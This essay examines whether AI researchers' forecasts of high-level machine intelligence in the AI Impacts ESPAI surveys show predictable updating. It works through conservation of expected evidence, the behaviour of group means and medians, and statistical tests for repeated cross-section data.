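# Testing rational updating with repeated surveys of different respondents

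## Rational updating and the two ways to survey it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which the research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI venues when they expect machines to reach various milestones. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, the 50% date was 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

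A thirteen-year shift in fourteen months is large, particularly since the same date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two later rounds, so the respondents had plenty to react to. But readers of the survey have asked whether the respondents learned something new or belatedly accepted what they should have expected all along. Some still suspect the latter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, like nearly everybody else, had expected slower progress. If experts make that mistake every time, an onlooker can guess which way their forecasts will move next.

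Probability theory has an exact standard for rational updating. Data for testing whether researchers meet it are hard to find, because AI Impacts surveys a largely new sample of them in each round.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Take the claim H that HLMI will exist by 2047, and some piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up next year, such as an AI system passing a demanding test. H can come true along with E or without it, so its probability splits into two parts:

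P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Suppose the person updates as Bayesians recommend, moving to P(H | E) if the evidence turns up and to P(H | not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is then the average of the credences they may hold next year, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The left-hand side is their credence today. With more than two possible pieces of news, the sum has more terms.

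Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this rule conservation of expected evidence. Statisticians already had the rule. The entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

Suppose someone's credence in H is 30%. They think there is a 1/4 chance of seeing E, which would raise their credence to 60%, and a 3/4 chance of not seeing it, which would lower it to 20%. Their expected future credence is 1/4 × 60% + 3/4 × 20% = 15% + 15% = 30%, the same as their current one. If they had said 40% today but expected the same two future credences with the same chances, they would expect to come down by ten points on average, and would have no reason to wait for the news before doing so.

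The same reasoning applies in each later year, so a rational person's credence is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given what the person knows now, equals its present value.

### Large revisions and foreseeable ones

A rational forecaster can know which way they will probably move, although people often state the rule as if it forbade this. The 30% forecaster, for example, knows that they will revise downward three times out of four. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives a starker case. You are 99% sure that a candidate won an election and are about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that your credence will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is zero. Updating is predictable, in the sense that counts against a forecaster, when someone could have foreseen the *average* direction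 of the revisions from information already available, taking the size of each possible move into account.

Carlsmith borrows another example from Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI. You are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. If there is, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign and go up to 10%, but there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and drop to zero. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, and dangerous only if it arrives, may be in a similar position and can reasonably expect to become slightly more worried.

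No one should think there is more than a one-in-two chance that their credence will double, or more than a one-in-ten chance that it will grow tenfold. If a person with a credence of 5% had a 60% chance of reaching 10% or higher, their average future credence would be at least 6%, so they should already be at 6% or more. Carlsmith applies this to his own record. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. In 2021 he should have considered such a large increase less likely than not. He allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but also that the first number may have been wrong.

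Rational updating also limits how likely repeated swings are. One commenter on the essay considers a person who expects their estimate to move back and forth between 20% and 30%. The probability of a move up is at most 2/3 and that of a move down at most 7/8, so ten round trips in a row should have a probability of no more than half a percent.

None of this limits how far a rational person can move when something surprising happens. The forecaster in the worked example doubled a credence, from 30% to 60%, and was rational to do so. We therefore can't conclude much from the size of ESPAI's thirteen-year shift. The important question is whether the 2022 respondents, given what they knew, should already have given answers closer to those of the 2023 respondents.

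The two forecasts must also concern the same event, because a revision is the change in one person's forecast of one event between two rounds. This is easy to overlook when forecasts are given as dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so on the figures used there, the calendar date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The martingale property applies to a person's credence that HLMI will exist by some fixed year. It does not generally apply to the date at which that credence reaches 50%, which is a median.

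### Why a foreseeable revision is a fault

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the 6 p.m. news and updates it overnight for the 8 a.m. news. Someone reads the forecaster's manual of procedures and discovers that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever the overnight data are. The evening forecast is therefore flawed, whether or not it rains.

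Philosophers had usually backed this judgment with the betting argument that a person who foresees their own revision will accept a series of trades that is certain to lose them money. Van Fraassen had used this argument himself, but by 1995 he no longer wanted to rely on it and appealed instead to the forecaster's track record. Suppose the forecaster says "rain" when his probability is above two thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. Suppose also that on a hundred days his procedures led him to say "rain" in the evening and "some chance of rain" in the morning. His evening and morning announcements cannot both do well, because if it rained on fewer than two thirds of those days, too many of the evening announcements were false, and if it rained on more, the morning announcements were too timid.

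Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle, which he draws from this, requires a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. This is weaker than conservation of expected evidence, because the person who announced 40% while expecting to end up at 60% or 20% stays within the range but still fails the test of averages. Van Fraassen wanted a principle that would also cover people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers, and a range is about the most one can require of them.

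Carlsmith's essay offers a guess about how the fault arises with AI. Imagine someone in 2023 who thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, a future model, will be alarmingly capable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then they encounter the alarming model, and their estimate rises to 50%. Had they foreseen this reaction, their initial answer would have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The 24-point difference is predictable updating, caused by a failure to feel the force of something they already expected. This is a plausible account of how some AI researchers reacted to ChatGPT, but it remains untested until somebody compares what those researchers expected beforehand with how they reacted.

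Van Fraassen's title refers to a standard objection to the reflection principle. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will change his mind, but he has himself tied to the mast rather than adopt their opinions in advance. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) mentions Christensen among the critics who thought the principle had unpalatable consequences. One response is to restrict the principle to changes of mind that come from learning, and Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original version as being about "learning or favorable epistemic changes". Carlsmith makes the same allowance for a person with a flying phobia, who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board and is right to ignore this beforehand.

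The objection matters in practice for surveys because a foreseeable revision is evidence that two forecasts are inconsistent, but doesn't show which one was bad. If researchers got carried away in 2023, the later answers could be the mistaken ones.

A second complication, which gets less attention, is that the averages in the derivation use the person's own probabilities. The forecaster at 30% gives the evidence a 1/4 chance. If evidence of this kind in fact turns up three times out of four, an observer of many such cases would see credences rise from 30% to an average of 50%, even though every forecaster was coherent. The forecasters had the odds wrong, and whether to call the result predictable updating depends on whether anyone could have known the true odds at the time. Economists have met the same problem. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay points to work by Farmer, Nakamura and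 Steinsson on charts in which market expectations of interest rates seem to change predictably. A test on survey data therefore always tests both coherence and the accuracy of expectations. It also needs many revisions, because a single move from 30% to 60% looks the same whether or not the person was rational.

### Same questions, same people?

Everything so far concerns one person at two times, but surveys with several rounds don't always follow the same people. In a panel, researchers ask the same people the same questions in each round. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample the same questions each time. In a rotating panel, they replace part of the sample each round and keep the rest.

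Here are three imaginary surveys of the credence that HLMI will exist by 2047, each with three respondents per round. The percentages are the same in all three.

| Design | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average | Revisions visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | A 20%, B 30%, C 40% | A 50%, B 20%, C 50% | 30% → 40% | A +30, B −10, C +10 |
| Repeated cross-section | A 20%, B 30%, C 40% | D 50%, E 20%, F 50% | 30% → 40% | none |
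| Rotating panel | A 20%, B 30%, C 40% | D 50%, B 20%, C 50% | 30% → 40% | B −10, C +10 |

A newspaper would report the same ten-point rise in each case. In the panel, the rise comes from people changing their minds, mostly A. In the repeated cross-section, D, E and F may have held exactly these views a year earlier. If so, nobody revised their views, and the rise is a composition effect, a change in the average caused by a change in who is in the sample. In the rotating panel, the two people who stayed moved by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the whole rise comes from D replacing A.

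Real samples are much bigger than three, which helps. If researchers draw two large random samples from a population that hasn't changed, the difference between the averages is a good estimate of the average revision. But they still can't tell whether the people who moved their forecasts earlier this time had also done so last time, or whether the low forecasters made all the revisions.

A few individuals have made their revisions public. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that over three months Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The reasons they list include faster progress in agentic coding than they had expected. These are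 revisions in the strict sense, but two colleagues reading the same news are a very small panel.

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, drawn from a random half of the authors who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and received 738 responses. For 2023 it contacted every author it could find from six venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. Some people have probably answered more than once. AI Impacts assumes in its *FAQ*, which counts four rounds up to 2024, that some recipients remember an earlier survey. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one by Zhang and colleagues, and gave these earlier participants the same questions again to build a "matched panel". However, the published ESPAI results compare one round's whole sample with another's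 without linking any person's answers across rounds, and the released datasets are anonymized.

The survey's great advantage is that its wording has stayed nearly constant. For HLMI, respondents are to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts asks other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the two milestones sound almost alike, the 50% date for FAOL in 2023 was 2116, down from 2164 the year before but still some 70 years later than the date for HLMI. It would be odd for one person to believe both, and Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. But 1,714 people answered the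 first question and a separate 774 answered the second, so even within a single round the gap doesn't show that any respondent was inconsistent.

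## What individual rationality implies for a group's forecast

Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's credences, but a survey reports a figure for a whole group, such as the mean or median of the respondents' credences, or a date calculated from them. Some of these figures can move in a predictable direction even if every respondent is a perfect Bayesian. Before treating a shift in a survey as evidence of irrationality, we need to know how the same figure would behave in a group of rational people.

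### The mean credence

Take a group whose membership stays fixed, which rules out composition effects. Write p₁ to pₙ for the members' credences in some event today and q₁ to qₙ for their credences a year from now. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

E[(q₁ + … + qₙ) / n] = (E[q₁] + … + E[qₙ]) / n = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The last step applies conservation of expected evidence to each member. It also assumes that E is the same expectation throughout, although the rule holds for each person only under *their own* probabilities. The two don't conflict if the members share a prior, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. If they also have the same information today, the group's mean credence is a martingale, like each member's.

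AI researchers probably do not share a prior, since they read many of the same papers and still disagree. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) show in *Information Validates the Prior* that when two people have different priors, each expects informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. For a yes-or-no event, this holds whatever the two priors are.

Suppose a sign, such as an AI system passing a hard test next year, has a 40% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 15% chance if it isn't. Anne's credence in the event is 20% and Bob's is 50%, so Anne thinks the sign has a 20% chance of appearing and Bob thinks it has a 27.5% chance. Each can use Bayes' rule to work out what their credence in the event should become if the sign appears and if it doesn't.

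| | Today | If the sign appears | If it doesn't | What Anne expects | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne's credence | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 21.9% |
| Bob's credence | 50% | 72.7% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Mean | 35% | 56.4% | 28.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |

Anne expects the mean to fall by about a point, and Bob expects it to rise by about a point. An outsider with a credence of about 37% would expect no change. But if the coming evidence were certain to settle the question, the outsider would need a credence of 35% to expect no change, so no single credence makes the mean a martingale for every kind of evidence.

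Someone who was bullish about AI in 2022 could therefore have predicted that other researchers would move to earlier dates, and a sceptic could have predicted the opposite, without implying that anyone was incoherent. The bullish prediction came true, which counts in favor of the bullish prior but doesn't show that the other researchers' 2022 answers were incoherent.

### The median credence

A group's median forecast can move predictably even when everyone shares a prior. This is a problem because people who report group forecasts often prefer the median, which a few extreme answers barely affect.

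Suppose everyone in a large group starts at 20%, and each person looks for the sign privately, for instance by running their own experiment. Given the truth about the event, their results are independent. A person who finds the sign goes up to 40%, and a person who doesn't goes down to 15%. Each person has a 20% chance of finding it, so their expected credence is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%, as it should be.

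How many people raise their forecasts depends on whether the event is going to happen. If it is, 40% of the group will find the sign; if it isn't, 15% will. Neither share is a majority, so the median falls to 15% in both cases, and everyone in the group can predict this. (If the event is going to happen, the chance that a majority will find the sign is about 2% in a group of 101 and negligible in a group of 1,000.) The mean rises to 25% if the event is going to happen and falls to 18.75% if it isn't. The group gives these two cases probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the expected mean is still 20%.

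The members should not start at 15% in anticipation of the fall in the median, because 20% is each member's best estimate until they have run their experiments. As Carlsmith points out, people should generally expect to move toward the truth as evidence comes in, so those who think something unlikely should usually expect to find it less likely later. His river example is an exception, but in many groups with low credences, most members will lower their credence while a few raise theirs by a lot.

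*Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that psychologists have drawn the wrong conclusion from a similar pattern. Surveys regularly find that most drivers rate themselves as better than the median driver, and many researchers had taken this as proof of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra imagine equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. At first, nobody knows their own skill. After one period, 3/5 of the drivers have caused no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of them should think it 5/9 likely that they are in the top third. A clear majority now rationally rate themselves above average. The other 2/5 can rule out being highly skilled, and the beliefs of the whole population still average out to one third for each class. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), the published version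 of the argument, concludes that data of this kind can't show overconfidence on their own. By the same reasoning, we can't conclude that survey respondents updated predictably just because most of them moved the way an onlooker said they would.

The median in the example eventually responds to the truth. Suppose each person runs a second, equally informative experiment. People who have found the sign twice now forecast 64%, those who have found it once forecast 32%, and those who have never found it forecast 11%.

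| | At the start | After one experiment | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, if the event will happen | 20% | 25% | 29.6% |
| Mean, if it won't | 20% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Expected mean | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median, if the event will happen | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Median, if it won't | 20% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Expected median | 20% | 15% | 15.3% |

If the event is going to happen, the median first drops by a quarter and then more than doubles. A newspaper following the median would report that the group had grown sceptical and then panicked, even though every member simply applied Bayes' rule to their own results.

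### Private information and drift in the mean

In the table, the expected value of the mean stays at 20%, but once the mean moves, it keeps going in the same direction: 20%, 25%, 29.6% if the event will happen, and 20%, 18.8%, 17.6% if it won't. Anyone who saw a first published mean of 25% could have bet safely on a further rise.

None of the respondents could have made that bet when they answered, because they knew only their own results. The expected change in the mean is zero given the information that everyone in the group shares. A reader of the published survey knows more, because the average combines what thousands of people found out separately. If the respondents read the survey, they would realize that the average can be 25% only if the event is going to happen, and they would all raise their forecasts to 100%.

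This extreme result comes from assuming that thousands of people have independent evidence. AI researchers' evidence overlaps heavily, so we can learn much less from their average answer. But when people share a prior and hold some of their evidence privately, the average answer tends to move too little given what the group collectively knows, and then catches up as the evidence spreads.

Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, studied a related failure. Each person's expectation of their own future expectation equals their present one, but the group's average expectation of its own future average generally doesn't equal its present average. This is easiest to see when nobody will learn anything more. Suppose the event will happen and everyone has run one experiment, which brings the mean forecast to 25%. If each person then guesses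 the mean, those who forecast 40% will guess 21.3% and those who forecast 15% will guess 19.7%, so the average guess is 20.3%. People know that others have seen different evidence, so they guess that the mean is closer to the shared starting point than it is.

In Allen and colleagues' version, people estimate a quantity from a public figure and a private signal. If the two are equally precise, the average estimate lies halfway from the public figure to the truth, but the average estimate of that average lies only a quarter of the way. They used this to explain why prices may give too much weight to public information and adjust slowly to new facts when traders care about what others will pay next. The traders in their model share a prior, so the effect comes from private information and not from the kind of disagreement that Anne and Bob have.

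Modesto argues in *Testing the rationality of expectations using aggregate data* that averages taken from business surveys should fail the traditional tests of rationality even if every respondent is rational. For example, a regression of a consensus forecast's later errors on its earlier revisions can show a clear pattern that no individual could have exploited. In a survey of AI researchers, several consecutive shifts toward earlier dates would therefore not prove that any respondent was irrational, even if the same people had answered every time.

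### The median year

The forecasts discussed so far have been probabilities, but the ESPAI figure most readers remember is a year. Even a single person's median year can move predictably.

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2035, 2050 or 2100, so their median is 2050. They are about to hear news that is equally likely to be evidence for or against fast progress.

| | Weight on 2035 | Weight on 2050 | Weight on 2100 | Median year | Credence in arrival by 2050 |
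|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2050 | 66.7% |
| After encouraging news | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2035 | 80% |
| After discouraging news | 6.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2050 | 53.3% |
| Average of the two | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2042.5 | 66.7% |

The expected future value of each weight equals its present value, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but this isn't true of the median year. The median will either fall by fifteen years or stay where it is, so the researcher expects it to fall by seven and a half years on average, and could avoid this only by giving a wrong answer today.

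The direction in which the median is expected to move depends on the kind of news. If the same researcher instead had even odds of ending up with weights of 20%, 20% and 60% or of 46.7%, 46.7% and 6.7%, the median would move to 2100 in the first case and stay at 2050 in the second. The expected median would then be 2075, 25 years later than today's.

This is because a median is insensitive to most of the distribution. It moves only when enough probability shifts from one side of it to the other, and then it may jump a long way. A median is a quantile, the point below which a given share of the probability lies. According to *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017), an econometrics paper about decision-makers who care about quantiles instead of averages, neither linearity nor the law of iterated expectations holds for quantiles. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*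 (2026) lists the same two failures. The derivation for the mean credence relied on both properties.

A related mismatch appeared in forecasts from Metaculus, a site that collects predictions from the public. In a discussion titled *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent*, readers compared the site's forecast dates for two AI milestones with its forecast of the gap between them. One commenter suggested that the mismatch might come partly from the use of medians, because the median of a difference needn't equal the difference of the medians.

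A median can also stay the same when other parts of a forecast change. In the table, discouraging news cuts the researcher's credence in arrival by 2035 from 33% to 7%, but the median stays at 2050. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) was 2029 in early 2022, 2027 by the end of that year and still 2027 in January 2025. His credence in arrival by 2026, or by 2040, could have changed during the two years when his median didn't. Dates may also move later simply because AGI hasn't arrived. In a model by Davidson that Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains, each year without AGI counts as a failed trial and makes success in the next year look less likely.

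The *mean* year of arrival would be a martingale. In the example it is about 2062 today, and the news will move it to either 2051 or about 2072. But anyone who gives any weight to HLMI never arriving has no finite mean year, and everyone else's mean depends heavily on how they spread their probability over the distant future, which few people have thought about carefully.

The best figure to follow is therefore the group's mean probability of arrival by a fixed calendar year. "Within twenty years" is unsuitable because the end year would change between rounds.

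### Who moved?

Suppose a survey has done all this, with two large random samples from the same unchanging population. We then know the distribution of credences in each round almost exactly, but not how any individual's credence changed between rounds.

Half the researchers might say 10% and half 50% in both rounds. Those results would fit nobody changing their mind, everyone switching to the other answer, or equal numbers switching in each direction while the rest kept their answers.

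The distributions do put some limits on the possibilities. Let F be the share of people at or below some credence x in the first round, and G the share at or below some credence y in the second. Let J be the share who were at or below x in the first round *and* at or below y in the second. Then

max(0, F + G − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(F, G)

J can't be larger than F or G, so its upper limit is the smaller of the two. At most (1 − F) + (1 − G) of the group miss at least one condition, so at least F + G − 1 must meet both. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

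For example, suppose 60% of researchers gave a probability of 20% or less in the first round, and only 30% did in the second. Then between 0 and 30% of the group stayed at or below 20% in both rounds. So at least 30% of the group, and possibly as much as 60%, moved above 20%. Up to 30% may have moved from above 20% to 20% or below, but we can't tell from the surveys whether anyone did.

Rationality narrows things down further if all the news is private, meaning that each person receives their own evidence, independently of everybody else's. In the swap story, anyone who started at 10% was bound to rise by 40 points, which is as clear a case of predictable updating as one could invent. Rational revisions can't be foreseen from the credence a person starts with, so they are uncorrelated with it, and the variances simply add:

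variance of later credences = variance of earlier credences + variance of revisions

Private news should therefore spread credences out. If the two distributions are identical, the variance of the revisions is zero and nobody moved.

The exact condition is that the later distribution must be a mean-preserving spread of the earlier one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the name refers to each value in the earlier distribution spreading out into several possible values that average to the original. For example, a person at 50% might have even chances of going to 75% or 25%. A theorem proved by the mathematician Volker Strassen in 1965 supplies the converse. If the later distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the earlier one, the two samples can be paired up in at least one way so that nobody's revision was foreseeable from their starting point.

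*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) turns this theorem into a statistical test for cases where researchers can't match individuals across datasets. The test compares people's expectations with what later happened to a different sample from the same population. Later credences can replace outcomes, because a rational person's present credence is the expected value of either.

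The test requires that the mean credence be the same in both rounds and that, for every threshold y, the average shortfall below y be at least as large in the second round as in the first. Credences above y count as a shortfall of zero. Suppose half the group starts at 10% and half at 50%, and everyone says 30% in the second round. The mean is still 30%, but with y at 30%, the average shortfall drops from ten points to zero, so the group fails. However the two samples are paired up, everyone who started at 10% has gone up by 20 points and everyone who started at 50% has come down by 20.

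The test can detect departures from rationality that a comparison of means would miss. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues applied it to a New York Fed survey of what American household heads expected to earn. The expectations were about right on average, but the test rejected rationality at the 1% level. It rejected rationality for people without a college degree but not for those with one.

Passing the test proves little, however. The group in which everyone swapped places would pass, because a distribution counts as a mean-preserving spread of itself. The test can also miss serious mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of people are rational, 10% are too optimistic by a fixed amount and 10% are too pessimistic by the same amount. The test detects these biases only if that amount is at least 1.755 times the standard deviation of the unforeseeable shocks. Careless answers make detection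 harder, because random error in the second round widens the distribution just as private news does.

### Why common news breaks the test

The release of ChatGPT was common news rather than private news. Common news reaches all respondents and moves their forecasts together, and the spread test doesn't work for it.

In the earlier example, where everyone starts at 20%, the sign could instead be a single public event. Everyone then moves to 40% if it appears and to 15% if it doesn't. Each person has updated correctly, but the group fails the test either way, because the mean has changed and the distribution has not spread out. Conservation of expected evidence concerns the average over all possible outcomes. A large group approximates that average when news is private, since some members get good news and others bad, but when everyone gets the same news, the survey records only one of those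 outcomes.

Common news can also bring credences together. If researchers disagree because each has seen different experiments, a public report of all the results may leave everyone with the same opinion. That may be how the group with credences of 10% and 50% reached a unanimous 30%. Kartik and colleagues prove that people with different priors should also expect to disagree less after seeing the same evidence. A narrower distribution is therefore quite normal after public news, though it would be a sign of irrationality if the news were private. Most surveys will reflect some news of both kinds.

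One way to correct for a common shift is to estimate it and subtract it. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show how to do this for incomes. If a recession lowers the logarithm of everybody's income by the same amount, the difference between the two means gives that amount, and the test can then be applied to the shape of what remains. But credences don't all shift by the same amount. The public sign in the example raises a credence of 50% by 23 points, one of 20% by 20 points, and one of 2% by 3 points.

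One could still undo the shift with Bayes' rule if one knew how strong the evidence was. But when people dispute whether researchers overreacted or had been too slow, they are disputing how strongly ChatGPT should have counted as evidence for early HLMI. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues also show that if common shocks may affect people in sufficiently flexible ways, any distribution of expectations is arbitrarily close to one that rational people could have held, and no continuous test can distinguish the two.

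### Thousands of respondents, one piece of news

Common news also limits how much a survey can gain from its size. Write each person's revision as r = c + e, where c is the effect of the common news in that interval and e is the person's own deviation from it, independent of everyone else's. For a group of n people,

variance of the mean revision = variance of c + (variance of e) / n

Adding respondents shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the change in credences due to common news between rounds, c, has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that individual deviations have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 respondents, the mean revision has a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 1,714, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, it is 10.01. The large survey measures very accurately how far the group moved in that interval. But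 for testing whether the group *tends* to move in a foreseeable direction, it provides about one observation, as would a much smaller survey.

Economists have long known of this difficulty. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, illustrate it with households that divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return depends partly on a shock common to all of them. An economist who studies many households in a single year observes only one value of the shock. If the economist ignores the other values it could have taken, the risky asset looks safer than it was, and the households seem more afraid of risk than they are. In simulations of a more elaborate model, this mistake made estimated risk aversion five to six times too high. Adding households doesn't help, because data from one period contain no information about how much the shock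 varies. The remedy is to combine the household data with a long time series.

An analyst of AI surveys could make the same mistake. Researchers in 2022 may have given some weight to both a breakthrough and a slowdown, and then the breakthrough came. Nearly all their forecasts now look too cautious, even if they were reasonable at the time.

Following the same people doesn't remove the problem. Earlier studies of a panel of American families had assumed that a rational family's errors in forecasting its income are unrelated to anything it knew beforehand. Mariger and Shaw (1993), in *Unanticipated Aggregate Disturbances and Tests of the Life-Cycle Consumption Model*, point out that this holds over time but not necessarily across families in the same period, since an economic shock may hit some kinds of family harder than others. They found such a pattern in the data, and it had biased the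 earlier tests toward rejecting the model. Similarly, when the public sign appears, credences that started at 50% or 20% rise much more than those that started at 2%. An analyst with one interval of panel data would find that starting credences "predicted" the revisions, although the same credences would have predicted falls if the sign had not appeared.

Allowing for common shocks can change whether a test rejects rationality. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, used professional forecasters' individual answers and a method that allows for errors shared across forecasters. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs did not reject rationality. They attribute this partly to these two choices, the forecasters' financial incentives, and the use of initial rather than revised price data.

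A test of predictable updating therefore mainly needs more intervals. With the illustrative figures above, and assuming that the news in each interval is independent, detecting a foreseeable drift of five points per round at two standard errors would take about 16 intervals. The four rounds of ESPAI up to 2024 contain three intervals, enough to detect a drift only if it were nearly 12 points per round.

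## What the AI Impacts surveys show

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times but has published results from only three rounds, which leaves two intervals in which to look for a pattern. In October 2025 it described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they don't appear to have come out by early December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still takes its ESPAI figures from 2022 and 2023.

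The table gives the design and main results of the three published rounds. The details of the 2016 design come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and most of the rest comes from Grace and colleagues' paper on the later rounds. The last two rows concern a question about the long-run effects of HLMI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
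| Population | Authors at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML in 2015 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
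| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text. The 2017 paper put it 122 years after 2016, which agrees with 2138.

To get these dates, the researchers took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year at which the average curve reaches 50%, so it is the year by which the group's *mean credence* in arrival is 50%, not the median respondent's answer. Mean credence ought to behave like a martingale, and we can roughly estimate it from the dates. In 2022 the mean credence was 10% for arrival by 2029 and 50% for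 arrival by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% for arrival by 2047. In 2023 the mean credence for arrival by 2047 was 50%, so the thirteen-year shift amounts to a rise of about 17 percentage points.

### Two intervals that disagree

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later. Both 10% dates moved later, by four years for HLMI and fourteen for FAOL. Between 2022 and 2023, all four dates moved earlier. Someone extrapolating from the earlier changes in 2022 would have predicted almost no change for HLMI and another move toward later dates for FAOL, and the FAOL prediction would have been badly wrong.

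The disagreement over the first interval may be partly noise, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016. Grace and colleagues checked the second interval with Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the highest and lowest answers, so that a few people who say "never" can't decide the result. They applied it only to respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, not to those asked for the probability of arrival within a given number of years. The average wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years. A little over one year of each difference is the time that passed between the surveys, and the rest is too large to attribute to chance.

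So the people who answered in 2023 really did hold different views from those who answered in 2022. The test doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the difference.

Forecasts on the narrower questions moved much less. In all three rounds, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and each respondent got four of them. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. If each date were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

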